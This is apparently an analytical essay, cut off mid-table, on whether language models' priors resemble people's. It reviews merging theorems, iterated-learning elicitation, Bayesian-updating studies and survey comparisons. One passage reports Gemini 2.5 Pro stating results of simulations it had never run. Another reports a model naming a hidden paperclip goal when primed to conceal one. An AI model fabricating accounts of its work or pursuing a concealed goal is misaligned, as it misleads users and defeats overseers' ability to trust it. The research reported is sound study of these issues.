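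A better reply from defenders is that a network doesn't learn each context separately. It uses the same parameters for all its predictions, so a rule that works in common contexts usually carries over to rare ones. Otherwise, models could hardly answer new questions. But more than one rule can fit the common contexts, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. So the argument needs, as well as low loss on human text, Pope's claim that networks trained on human data generalise roughly as people do.

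### Predicting writers and sharing their beliefs

Even a model that matched human text perfectly would only match what people write, and people write about some things far more than others. Suppose a region has 10,000 wells, of which 1% are contaminated. Local newspapers report all 100 contaminated wells and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. A model that matched these reports exactly would give a probability of about 50% that a well in the news is contaminated. That is accurate for wells in the news, but the probability for a well chosen at random is 1%. Writers also leave out what their readers take for granted, and they exaggerate, joke and keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

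Defenders can point out that the same training data includes water-quality tables and textbooks that give the 1% figure. To predict all of these documents well, a model has to learn both figures and when each applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated on factual questions, which suggests that models often learn this. A base model may therefore have learned the right number, but whether it produces that number depends on the prompt and post-training.

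Even if everyone wrote exactly what they believe, their beliefs would differ. If half of all authors give a claim a probability of 10% and the other half give it 90%, the average is 50%, which is 40 percentage points from what any of them believes.

That sounds bad for the argument, but the mathematics offers some comfort. Let $p_i$ be the beliefs of author $i$, and let $w_i$ be the share of the text that the author wrote. For any person $j$, the total variation distance satisfies

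$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sum_i w_i p_i,\; p_j\Big) \le \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}(p_i, p_j)$$

The left-hand side is the person's distance from the average of all the authors, and the right-hand side is the person's average distance from a single author. So a model with exactly the average beliefs would be no further from the person than a randomly chosen author is, on average. In the example, both distances are 40 points, since half the authors agree with the person and the other half are 80 points away.

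This seems to me the most defensible version of the argument, but its conclusion is weaker than the original one. A model would be about as close to people as writers are to one another, which isn't very close on contested questions. The shares $w_i$ also depend on how much each author writes and which texts the developers keep. Someone from a group that publishes little could be far from the average author, and then the bound would allow the model to be far from them too.

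A model that predicts a mixture of authors also updates differently from a person reading the same text. Suppose that 90% of the worried authors in the example begin their articles in an alarmed tone, and only 10% of the others do. After an alarmed opening, the model should raise its forecast of the author's stated probability from 50% to 82%, because the author is probably one of the worried ones. A person who reads the same opening learns about the author but perhaps nothing about the claim. The model's 82% is a correct forecast of the article, but it is a poor guide to what a reader should believe.

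Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects a single character from the mixture. The choice of character can affect beliefs that seem unrelated to the training. For example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. As Marks and colleagues explain it, a speaker who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the model adopted other beliefs that fit. An assistant could therefore have the consistent beliefs of a human-like character, and those beliefs could still be far from any living person's.

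Some of the characters a model can take on aren't human. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They suggest countering this by adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, which would be another case of developers choosing the distribution that a model learns from.

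A model may also represent human beliefs or values without acting on them, just as a historian can predict what a medieval physician would have prescribed and still go to a modern doctor. Bensinger's distinction between modelling people and being like them applies most strongly here, because accurate predictions of human opinion don't show which opinions a system uses to make its own decisions.

Marks and colleagues reply that the easiest way for a network to satisfy post-training is to reuse what it already has. Developers reward behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person might show, and the base model can already simulate such people. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. Experiments by Templeton and colleagues also support the argument. They found components of a network's activity that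 are strong when people in the training text are sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic. When they artificially strengthened one of these components, the Assistant behaved in the corresponding way.

This is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour depends on representations of human traits. The evidence about beliefs is weaker, because a network could reuse the human concept of risk and attach different probabilities to it. Marks and colleagues also warn that reused representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common in existing studies than it is.

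### Would shared evidence remove the remaining difference?

If the priors still differ, defenders can appeal to shared evidence, citing a classic theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose two agents watch the same endless series of observations and assign zero probability to exactly the same events. Then both should be certain that their predictions will merge, meaning that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole remaining future will shrink to zero.

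To see why, let $L$ be the ratio of Tom's probability for an entire infinite series to Ruth's. (Each probability may be zero for an individual series, but agreement about what is possible ensures that the ratio has a well-defined, finite value.) Let $L_n$ be the same ratio for the first $n$ observations alone. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their probabilities for the rest of the series is

$$\frac{L}{L_n}$$

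$L_n$ is also Ruth's expectation of $L$ after $n$ observations. As observations accumulate, that expectation approaches $L$, so the ratio approaches 1 and Ruth's and Tom's forecasts converge.

The condition covers events that depend on the whole series, not only on finite parts of it. Suppose Ruth is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and Tom is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both give a positive probability to every finite run of flips, but Ruth gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is 60%, and Tom gives it probability one. They will never agree about the next flip, however many flips they see. So a language model can give some probability to every possible sentence and still not meet the theorem's condition.

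The mixture of authors supports the defenders' case. Suppose a model's predictions are a weighted average over many ways of predicting, and yours has weight $w$. The model's probability for any series of observations is then at least $w$ times yours, so its total log loss exceeds yours by at most $\log(1/w)$. With a weight of one in a million, the excess is at most 13.8 nats, however long the series, so the model will soon predict almost as well as you do. Real networks only approximate such averages, but this is a good reason to expect a model to adapt quickly to a person whose outlook is common in its training data.

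Merging applies only to beliefs about what both agents will later observe. Their beliefs about a hidden fact can continue to differ. The usual results about learning assume that agents know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that slight uncertainty about these probabilities can be enough to prevent agreement forever.

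Test strips can illustrate a version of their argument. Ruth and Tom repeatedly test one well and never see a laboratory report. Ruth expects strips to turn red 90% of the time in contaminated wells and 10% in clean ones. Tom expects 89% and 11%. For each rate, both are 99% sure that the true value is within 0.1 percentage points of their own estimate, and they spread the other 1% evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%.

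In the long run, 90% of the strips turn red. Both of them now know the red rate $r$, and their odds of contamination are

$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{f(r \mid \text{contaminated})}{f(r \mid \text{clean})}$$

where $f$ is the probability density that each of them gave to that rate in advance.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of contamination | 20% | 5% |
| Expected red rate, contaminated well | 90% | 89% |
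| Expected red rate, clean well | 10% | 11% |
| Density ratio at a red rate of 90% | about 50,000 | 1 |
| Final probability of contamination | 99.99% | 5% |
| Forecast for the next strip | 90% red | 90% red |

Ruth sees exactly the rate she expected from a contaminated well. Tom sees a rate he expected from neither kind of well, so he concludes that the strips are faulty in some unknown way and are no evidence about the well. Their forecasts for the next strip have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but their beliefs about the well are further apart than at the start. Before the first test, each was 99% sure of learning the truth while the other's belief stayed where it was, Tom's at 5% and Ruth's at 20%.

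Reducing their uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. If both become 99.9% sure and narrow their ranges further, Tom stays at 5%, because 90% still lies outside his ranges.

Defenders can answer that the example depends on how Ruth and Tom distribute their doubts over possible rates. Acemoglu and colleagues found that long-run beliefs nearly agree when uncertainty is small and doubts fall off quickly away from the expected rate, as in a normal distribution. If the distribution has heavier tails, substantial disagreement can remain. Nobody knows which case better describes a language model's doubts about its sources, or a person's.

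A better solution is to observe the hidden fact. If a laboratory tests the water and both trust the result, the strips no longer matter. But there may never be such a test for questions like why a politician resigned or what would have happened under a different policy. A person and a model could be given the same documents, predict the next one equally well, and still disagree because they treat different sources as reliable.

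## Experiments that elicit a model's prior and compare it with people's

The probabilities a model states may not be the ones it uses, so asking a model and people for the same probabilities may not measure the distance between their priors. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, how much weight various measurements should carry in predicting five medical outcomes. Before showing it any real cases, they then had it make predictions for invented patients and worked out the weights those predictions implied. The stated and implied weights differed on all five tasks. The implied ones were often close to zero, as if the model had little information about which measurements mattered. Psychologists can't simply ask people for their priors either, and one of their solutions is to infer a prior from a long chain of ordinary judgements.

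### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each answer generates the data for the next question. The method began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners share a prior, and each answers by drawing at random from their posterior, the answers eventually follow the prior, whatever data the chain started from. Kalish and colleagues confirmed this with people, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). Their participants learned how one quantity depends on another, and within four generations their answers settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship the first learner saw.

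Suppose Ruth wants to know what Tom believes about the share of contaminated wells in a district. Tom thinks the share is either 20% or 80%, and his prior gives the higher figure a probability of 1/4. Ruth tells him whether one well is contaminated, and he names one of the two figures. She then invents another well, making it contaminated with the probability he named, and asks again. Tom picks each answer at random according to his posterior, which gives the higher figure a probability of 4/7 (57%) after a contaminated well and 1/13 (8%) after a clean one.

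| Round | Chance that Tom names 80%, if the first well comes from an 80% district | The same, if it comes from a 20% district |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 18% |
| 2 | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 26% | 25% |

Both chains approach 25%, Tom's prior. To see why they stay there, suppose the figures $h$ already occur with their prior probabilities $p(h)$. Drawing a well $d$ from each figure gives pairs with probability $p(h)\,p(d \mid h)$. Replacing $h$ with a new draw from $p(h \mid d)$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the new figures also follow $p(h)$.

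The argument holds only if Tom draws his answers from his posterior and Ruth generates wells in the way Tom assumes they arise.

### GPT-4's priors

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) was the first study to use this method on a language model through its prompts. Zhu and Griffiths chose tasks that psychologists had already given to people. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4, at a setting that makes its answers partly random.

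One group of tasks concerned the strength of causes. GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments had switched on a gene without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had done so with it. It then estimated the corresponding numbers for 100 new fragments, and the counts for the next round were generated from these estimates. The chains settled after seven or eight rounds, on priors that closely resembled people's. Four versions with other cover stories gave similar results.

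In an experiment on proportions, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. Its answers drifted towards 0 and 100, much as people's had in a similar experiment.

The everyday quantities were men's lifespans, film takings and running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. For lifespans, GPT-4 was given a man's current age and predicted his age at death. The next man's age was a random number between 1 and that prediction. GPT-4's most common values matched people's, but the rest of the distribution sometimes didn't. The clearest mismatch was in the pharaohs' reigns, which people tend to overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic, so a model's prior can differ from people's because it is more accurate.

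Zhu and Griffiths had access only to published graphs of the human results, so they judged the match by eye and give no figure for the distance. They also checked whether the causal priors helped predict further judgements by GPT-4. When the protein promoted the gene, predictions based on the elicited prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions based on a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. When the protein suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though predictions from the elicited prior had a slightly larger typical error. These results are only weak evidence that the chains found the prior GPT-4 uses.

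They also applied the method to questions with no known human prior, such as when superhuman AI will arrive, for which the median answer was 2042. Each prompt gave a year for human-level AI, chosen at random between 2024 and the previous answer. Choosing the year this way assumes a particular relationship between the two dates. If GPT-4's answers reflected a different one, the chain may not have settled on the model's prior.

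### Answers that aren't random draws

GPT-4's coin results imply, oddly, that it expects most coins to land on the same side nearly every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers the simpler explanation that a model might just repeat the proportion it was shown, predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing 7 in 10. That proportion is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and it doesn't depend on any prior.

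Such a chain still ends at the extremes. If it starts with 7 heads, the next ten flips come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so the next count may be 6, 8 or 9. The count drifts until it reaches 0 or 10, and then stays there. Since the average count doesn't change from round to round, this chain ends at all heads 70% of the time and at all tails 30% of the time. If $\theta$ is the current proportion of heads, the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ falls by a tenth in every round, so after 12 rounds it is 28% of its starting value. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior". A person who repeated proportions would produce the same pattern, so the objection also applies to some of the human data.

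They propose starting the chains from different values. If a model draws its answers from a posterior, every start should lead to the same distribution, whereas a model that repeats proportions will end up in different places. They tried this on six models, which did not include the original GPT-4:

- GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting value, just as the formula for repeated proportions predicts.
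- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results from every start, but without the peaks at the extremes. The two Claude models centred on 50% heads and Llama favoured low values.
- GPT-4o always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at the other extreme. Gemma 2 2B had the opposite tendency.

On lifespans, all six models gave consistent results from every start.

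The test can expose a false prior, but passing it doesn't show that a prior is real. GPT-4o's coin answers hardly depended on the starting point, yet Cui and Yu still don't treat them as a belief about coins. Or suppose Tom always names whichever figure he thinks more probable, 80% after a contaminated well and 20% after a clean one. The starting point soon stops mattering, but he ends up naming 80% half the time, twice as often as his prior warrants. Similarly, a model that predicted 78 for every man under 70 would pass the lifespan test. Its answers would show roughly how long it expects men to live, but their spread would come mostly from the random ages in the prompts and reveal little about the model's uncertainty.

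### Whether models update as Bayesians

In-context learning is learning from the contents of a prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Iterated in-context learning assumes that this works like Bayes' rule, and theorists have some reason to expect that it does. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's prediction error into unavoidable uncertainty and a "Bayes gap", the difference between the trained model and an ideal Bayesian. Researchers have to measure how large that gap is in a real assistant.

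Early measurements were discouraging. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models' predictions drift when they invent their own data. For example, a model that has read the results for 50 patients in a drug trial can invent results for several more before it predicts the next one. Inventing results shouldn't change a Bayesian's prediction on average. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly met this condition when they invented a few results, but their predictions drifted when they invented many. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's updating matched Bayes' rule on data about diabetes but not heart disease.

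The coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues showed that a poor prior can cause much of a model's error. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models with a Bayesian who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After 3 heads in 4 flips, this Bayesian gives the next flip a 67% chance of heads. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

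Reasoning greatly changes these results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models in invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein. The prompt contained a prior over the classes, the probabilities of all the measurements, and the results so far, so any error came from the updating. When models had to answer immediately, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. When three of them could reason first, their posteriors were almost exactly right. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* also found that extended reasoning greatly improves how models combine evidence.

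A Bayesian's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues asked models for related forecasts, such as the chances of several mutually exclusive results, and looked for sets of answers that would guarantee a bookmaker a profit. When they asked for each forecast in a separate chat, models usually gave such answers in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for the related forecasts in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

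The newest models do better even in separate chats. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven of them for the probability of an event, such as a news report being true, and for the three probabilities needed to calculate it: that the source is careful, that the event occurs if the source is careful, and that it occurs if the source isn't. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 1.5 percentage points of the calculated ones, and Claude Opus 5.5's were within 1.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies, which remained when Potash reworded the questions.

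All this creates a problem for iterated in-context learning. The published prompts ask only for a single number, each in a fresh conversation, and models have been least Bayesian under these conditions. Allowing them to reason should improve their updating, but a model that has calculated its posterior will probably report its best estimate every time, the behaviour Cui and Yu warned about. With current models, it may be better to ask for the whole distribution and check it against the model's decisions.

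### Everyday inferences

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) uses 210 items, each giving a fact and a possible consequence, such as an accident on the highway and worse traffic than usual. Judging how likely the consequence is depends almost entirely on background beliefs, so the items come close to measuring priors about ordinary life directly.

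A total of 328 native English speakers in Britain, the United States and Canada rated the likelihood of the consequences on a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 to 30 people rating each item. Thirty new people then rated a sample of 30 items, and another 30 rated the same sample with slightly different wording. The average ratings put the items in almost the same order each time, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. Eight reasoning models each answered every item 30 times: Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6.

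When people considered a consequence very likely or very unlikely, the models generally agreed. The differences were largest for items that people rated near the middle, because the models seldom gave middling answers. GPT-5 gave them more often than some of the other models, but it rarely chose the very middle of the scale. People also disagreed most with each other about these items, but the new group of people still arrived at similar medians, so the models failed to match a pattern that human groups reproduce reliably. If a model assigns a probability of 85% where the typical person assigns 50%, their prior distance on that question is 0.35.

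The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's 30 answers were less spread out than the human ones on every item. Raising the randomness setting made models produce gibberish before their answers became as varied as people's, and asking them to play different characters had little effect. In a sample of 30 items, more reasoning never changed a model's median answer significantly. The combined answers of all eight models came closer to the human distribution, but not as close as the answers of a second group of people.

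This lack of variety does not by itself mean that a model disagrees much with individual people. The spread of thirty people's answers reflects their different beliefs, while the spread of thirty answers from one model reflects only the randomness of its output. Suppose that people's ratings are spread evenly between 40 and 60 and a model always gives a rating of 50. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the measure Kamath and colleagues used, is then 5 points, while the distance between two large groups of people would be almost 0. The model therefore fails to reproduce the human distribution. But it differs from a randomly chosen person by 5 points on average, which is less than the average of 6.7 points between two randomly chosen people. The difference in medians is better evidence that models and people have different priors.

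However, this narrow spread is a problem for iterated learning, which requires answers that reflect the model's uncertainty. When Kamath and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it gave almost the same number each time.

### Asking for priors and likelihoods separately

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) measures priors separately from interpretations of the evidence, using an experiment that Cao and colleagues ran on people in 2019. Participants are told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They give the probability that the man is the doctor, which is their prior. They then learn that the man (or, for others, the woman) recently performed surgery, and give a posterior. They also estimate what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, which supplies the likelihoods, and some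 participants give these estimates first. Vitali and Banaji collected 420 sets of answers each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and compared them with those of 294 people.

GPT-4o's median prior that the man was the doctor was 73%, similar to people's. Claude's was 67%, nearer to even. The models differed more from people in their likelihoods. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, whereas people allowed for some. When that likelihood is zero, the prior doesn't matter, because whoever performed surgery must be the doctor.

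As an invented example, suppose the woman performed surgery, which half of doctors and 5% of nurses do. With a prior of 67% that the man is the doctor, the probability that she is the doctor is 83%. Raising the prior to 73% lowers this to 79%, while reducing the nurses' share to zero raises it to 100%. So a small disagreement about rare events can affect the posterior more than an ordinary difference between priors.

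In a second study, the pair were a pilot and a flight attendant, and the evidence was that one of them had talked to air traffic control. Both models had a higher prior than people that the man was the pilot. Their posteriors were also higher, and their answers varied less. The higher prior need not be a mistake, since most airline pilots are men. It also did not appear in the hospital study, so it is not evidence that models generally have stronger expectations about gender and jobs than people do.

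The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to how participants judge someone else. After the pilot questions, they learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X considered the man more likely to be a doctor. People rated this statement as somewhat unfair and unintelligent, even though they had just used similar reasoning. On a scale from 1 to 7, their median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human inconsistency and exaggerate it.

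That conclusion seems doubtful for the models. If no nurse performs surgery, according to almost all of their answers in the first study, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The models' ratings may be too harsh, but rating the statement inaccurate is consistent with their own likelihoods. The same rating is harder to justify for people who think some nurses perform surgery.

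The order of the questions also affected the models. In the hospital study, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it gave the likelihoods first, but the median was 95% when it gave them last. People showed a smaller effect in that study and none in the pilot study. For four of Potash's seven models, rewording the questions also typically changed the mismatch between direct and calculated answers by about 0.5 in log odds, or 12 percentage points near the middle of the scale. A gap of a few points between people and a model measured with only one wording could easily be due to that wording.

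If neither the person nor the model has private information, their prior distance must be at least as large as the gap between their answers to any single question. But matching answers don't set an upper limit, however many there are, since the priors may differ on a question that nobody asked. Two problems about jobs and 210 about daily life cover very little of what a person and a model might discuss. The gap also depends on which people take part, and native English speakers recruited online may be closer to a model's training text than most people are.

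## Surveys that put the same questions to models and people

Pollsters and psychologists have put thousands of questions to large samples of people, and researchers can put the same questions to a model. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, describe how Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Durmus and colleagues extended the method to more than 60 countries. Both teams compared the share of people who chose each answer with the model's distribution over the same answers.

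Surveys cover far more subjects than laboratory problems do, but many of their questions are about values. A person who wants higher taxes and a model whose answers favour lower ones may assign the same probabilities to the consequences of each policy. Different answers to such a question are therefore only weak evidence of different priors.

### The human baseline

Two samples from the same population will differ by chance, so researchers need to know how much distance chance alone would produce. They can estimate this by splitting the human sample at random and comparing the halves. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 1,023 ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The halves differed by 0.006 in KL divergence and by 0.064 scale points in Wasserstein distance.

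Sampling error is enough to explain that. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, so with about 511 in each half, the two averages would typically differ by 0.06. With ten times as many ratings, they would differ by only 0.02. It would be misleading to say that a model at a distance of 0.32 is "five times as far from people as people are from each other", because that ratio depends on the size of the survey. The baseline is useful for checking whether a gap is real, but not for judging how large it is.

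*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scores simulated survey respondents from 0 to 1 on several kinds of resemblance to real ones. For matching the distribution of answers, a second human sample scores 0.99 and no language model scores above 0.90. For reproducing differences between demographic groups, a second sample of 100 people scores only 0.53. This comparison is too noisy to use, because a model with a low score may be no worse than real people.

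### Models in the place of participants

Proma and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people rated how much they believed a political statement, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. They used data from 341 participants, who each completed three rounds on immigration or on oil and fuel. They gave a model each participant's demographic details and personality scores and asked it to rate the same statements in character. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 120 billion parameters.

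All the models were much further from the human distribution than the two halves of the human sample were from each other. The models' KL divergences ranged from 0.085 to 2.57 and their Wasserstein distances from 0.28 to 1.40. The difference was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models.

People's average rating was 2.25. Models that reason before answering averaged 1.45, and the others averaged 2.55. For several models, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the averages, so the whole distribution is shifted in one direction. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising the false ones. If so, part of the gap comes from the models being right more often, as with GPT-4's estimates of pharaohs' reigns.

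They also compared each model's first ratings with those of the people it was imitating. The best correlation was 0.31, for Llama 3.3 70B. That is low, but a short profile leaves out most of what determines a person's opinions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compares language models with an ordinary statistical model on two questions about vaccines that 340 people had answered. The statistical model, fitted to people's answers using six facts about each person, reached agreement scores of 0.34 and 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models given the same six facts scored between 0.14 and 0.43. Richer profiles help a good deal. Proma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given interview material reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

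In the second stage, people changed their ratings less than the models did. To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues took the gap between a participant's first rating and the average of the ratings they saw, and correlated it with the change that followed. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. The difference was significant for 8 of those models. The exception was Qwen3 4B, at −0.02. The models' changes were only weakly correlated with those of the people they were imitating.

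Proma and colleagues conclude that models are more conformist than people. This may be partly due to the prompts, which included instructions to consider neighbours' opinions and to give a reason for the "update", whereas the human participants only had the option to change. Conformity is also not necessarily a mistake. In the agreement theorems, other people's opinions are evidence, and an agent who ignores them reasons badly.

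In the last stage, participants chose whose ratings they wanted to keep seeing. The models' choices were quite similar to people's, but seven of the nine models tested chose others whose average rating was further from their own first rating. The distance was up to 1.60 points for these models, compared with 0.95 for people.

### Is the world good, safe, enticing and alive?

When a model plays a participant, it is predicting what someone else would say. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, also questioned models without giving them a role. They used the Primals Inventory, an 18-item questionnaire about what kind of place the world is. Each item is scored from 0 to 5, and the human norms come from 5,171 adults.

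| Scale | What a high score means | Human average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is good overall | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Safe | It is safe and cooperative, not dangerous and cut-throat | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | It is abundant and worth exploring, not dull | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | It is animate and has intentions, not mechanical and indifferent | 3.01 | 1.15 |

These beliefs are closer to priors than most survey answers are. Someone who thinks the world is dangerous will presumably give a higher probability to a sinister explanation for a noise at night.

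Eight models from six companies answered the questionnaire ten times each, one item at a time. Their average was below the human average on all four scales, with the largest gap on Alive and the smallest on Enticing. The models also differed less from one another than people do. Claude Opus 5 was close to the human average on Good, Safe and Enticing, while GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe. The human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so a different population might be closer to the models or further from them.

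Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the same items to the base model Llama 3.1 70B and to its post-trained version to find out where the gap comes from. The base model scored within the human range on every scale except Enticing, where it scored slightly below it. Post-training significantly lowered the other three scores, to below the human range and close to the scores of the other eight models, but made no clear difference to Enticing. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in people's requests may come to describe the world as more harmful.

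The fall after post-training is clear, but some of the base model's human-like scores could come from inconsistent answers, which pull an average towards the middle of the scale. A model that answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the average, as in the study's charts, 2.5 falls inside it for Safe and Alive, just outside it for Good and well outside it for Enticing. The base model's answers also varied more from one run of the survey to the next.

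### Other comparisons before and after post-training

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, the models answered interview questions as a member of the public would, and another model sorted their replies into the survey's categories. In a second test, the models estimated what share of the public had chosen each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers.

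| Model | Answering as people: base | Answering as people: post-trained | Estimating shares: base | Estimating shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the models much worse at answering like a population but, in two cases out of three, better at describing one. A model can therefore describe people's opinions well without answering as they do. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of it.

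Here, too, the base models did well partly because they spread their answers out. A uniform distribution over the options gives a distance of 0.271, and the base models beat that in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, they beat the uniform distribution in 20 of 21, so their wrong answers were close to the right ones.

Models do more than recall published results when they estimate survey answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested a model on questions from a new survey. The model's predicted average answers correlated at 0.71 with the real ones, compared with 0.22 for predictions copied from the most similar question of the year before. The model was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people, with a correlation of 0.31.

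Other studies also find that post-training matters, but they disagree on the direction of its effect. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training had moved three small models' answers away from people's on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training moved early Llama models in a direction well away from the human average but moved Qwen models almost straight towards it.

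Developers' choice of post-training examples may explain such differences. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), models acquire most of their stated values during fine-tuning on example responses, and later training on preferences changes them little. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of chats, made it much more likely to take a neutral position on immigration. Fine-tuning it on another collection, Alpaca, instead made it more likely to express support.

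### Which people?

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) objected that researchers were comparing models with "human" performance as if people everywhere were alike. According to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), it found that GPT models answered the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, most like people from places culturally similar to the United States.

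Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested newer models on 144 questions from the same survey and compared them with people in 66 countries. They asked each model for a percentage for every answer and scored how well these matched each country's responses, from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. For most countries, the average of all countries' responses was a closer match than the model's answers. One would expect this if the model had learned from a mixture of authors that gave some countries much more weight than others.

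The language of the question also affects the models' answers. When Liu and colleagues asked in Chinese instead of English, the models' average match with China rose from 0.81 to 0.84. A bilingual user may therefore get slightly different opinions in each language.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. The score is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answers and the model's, with each gap divided by the number of options for that question. Models were closer to people with more education, people with higher incomes and less religious people. Sweden scored highest and Bulgaria lowest, with a difference of 0.09. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims, and women 0.01 higher than men.

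The choice of model mattered more than any of these, with average scores ranging from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. But Claude Opus 4.7 tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so a high score can reflect neutrality as well as agreement. Country and 15 social characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so most of the variation was between people who were alike in those respects.

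### Two people, or a person and a model

None of these distances directly answers the question that matters for disagreement, which is whether a person is further from a model than from another person. The ratings that Proma and colleagues collected allow a rough answer. If two ratings come at random from distributions with averages $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the typical gap between them (the square root of the average squared difference) is

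$$\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

| Compared with people | Average rating (standard deviation) | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance | Typical gap from a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
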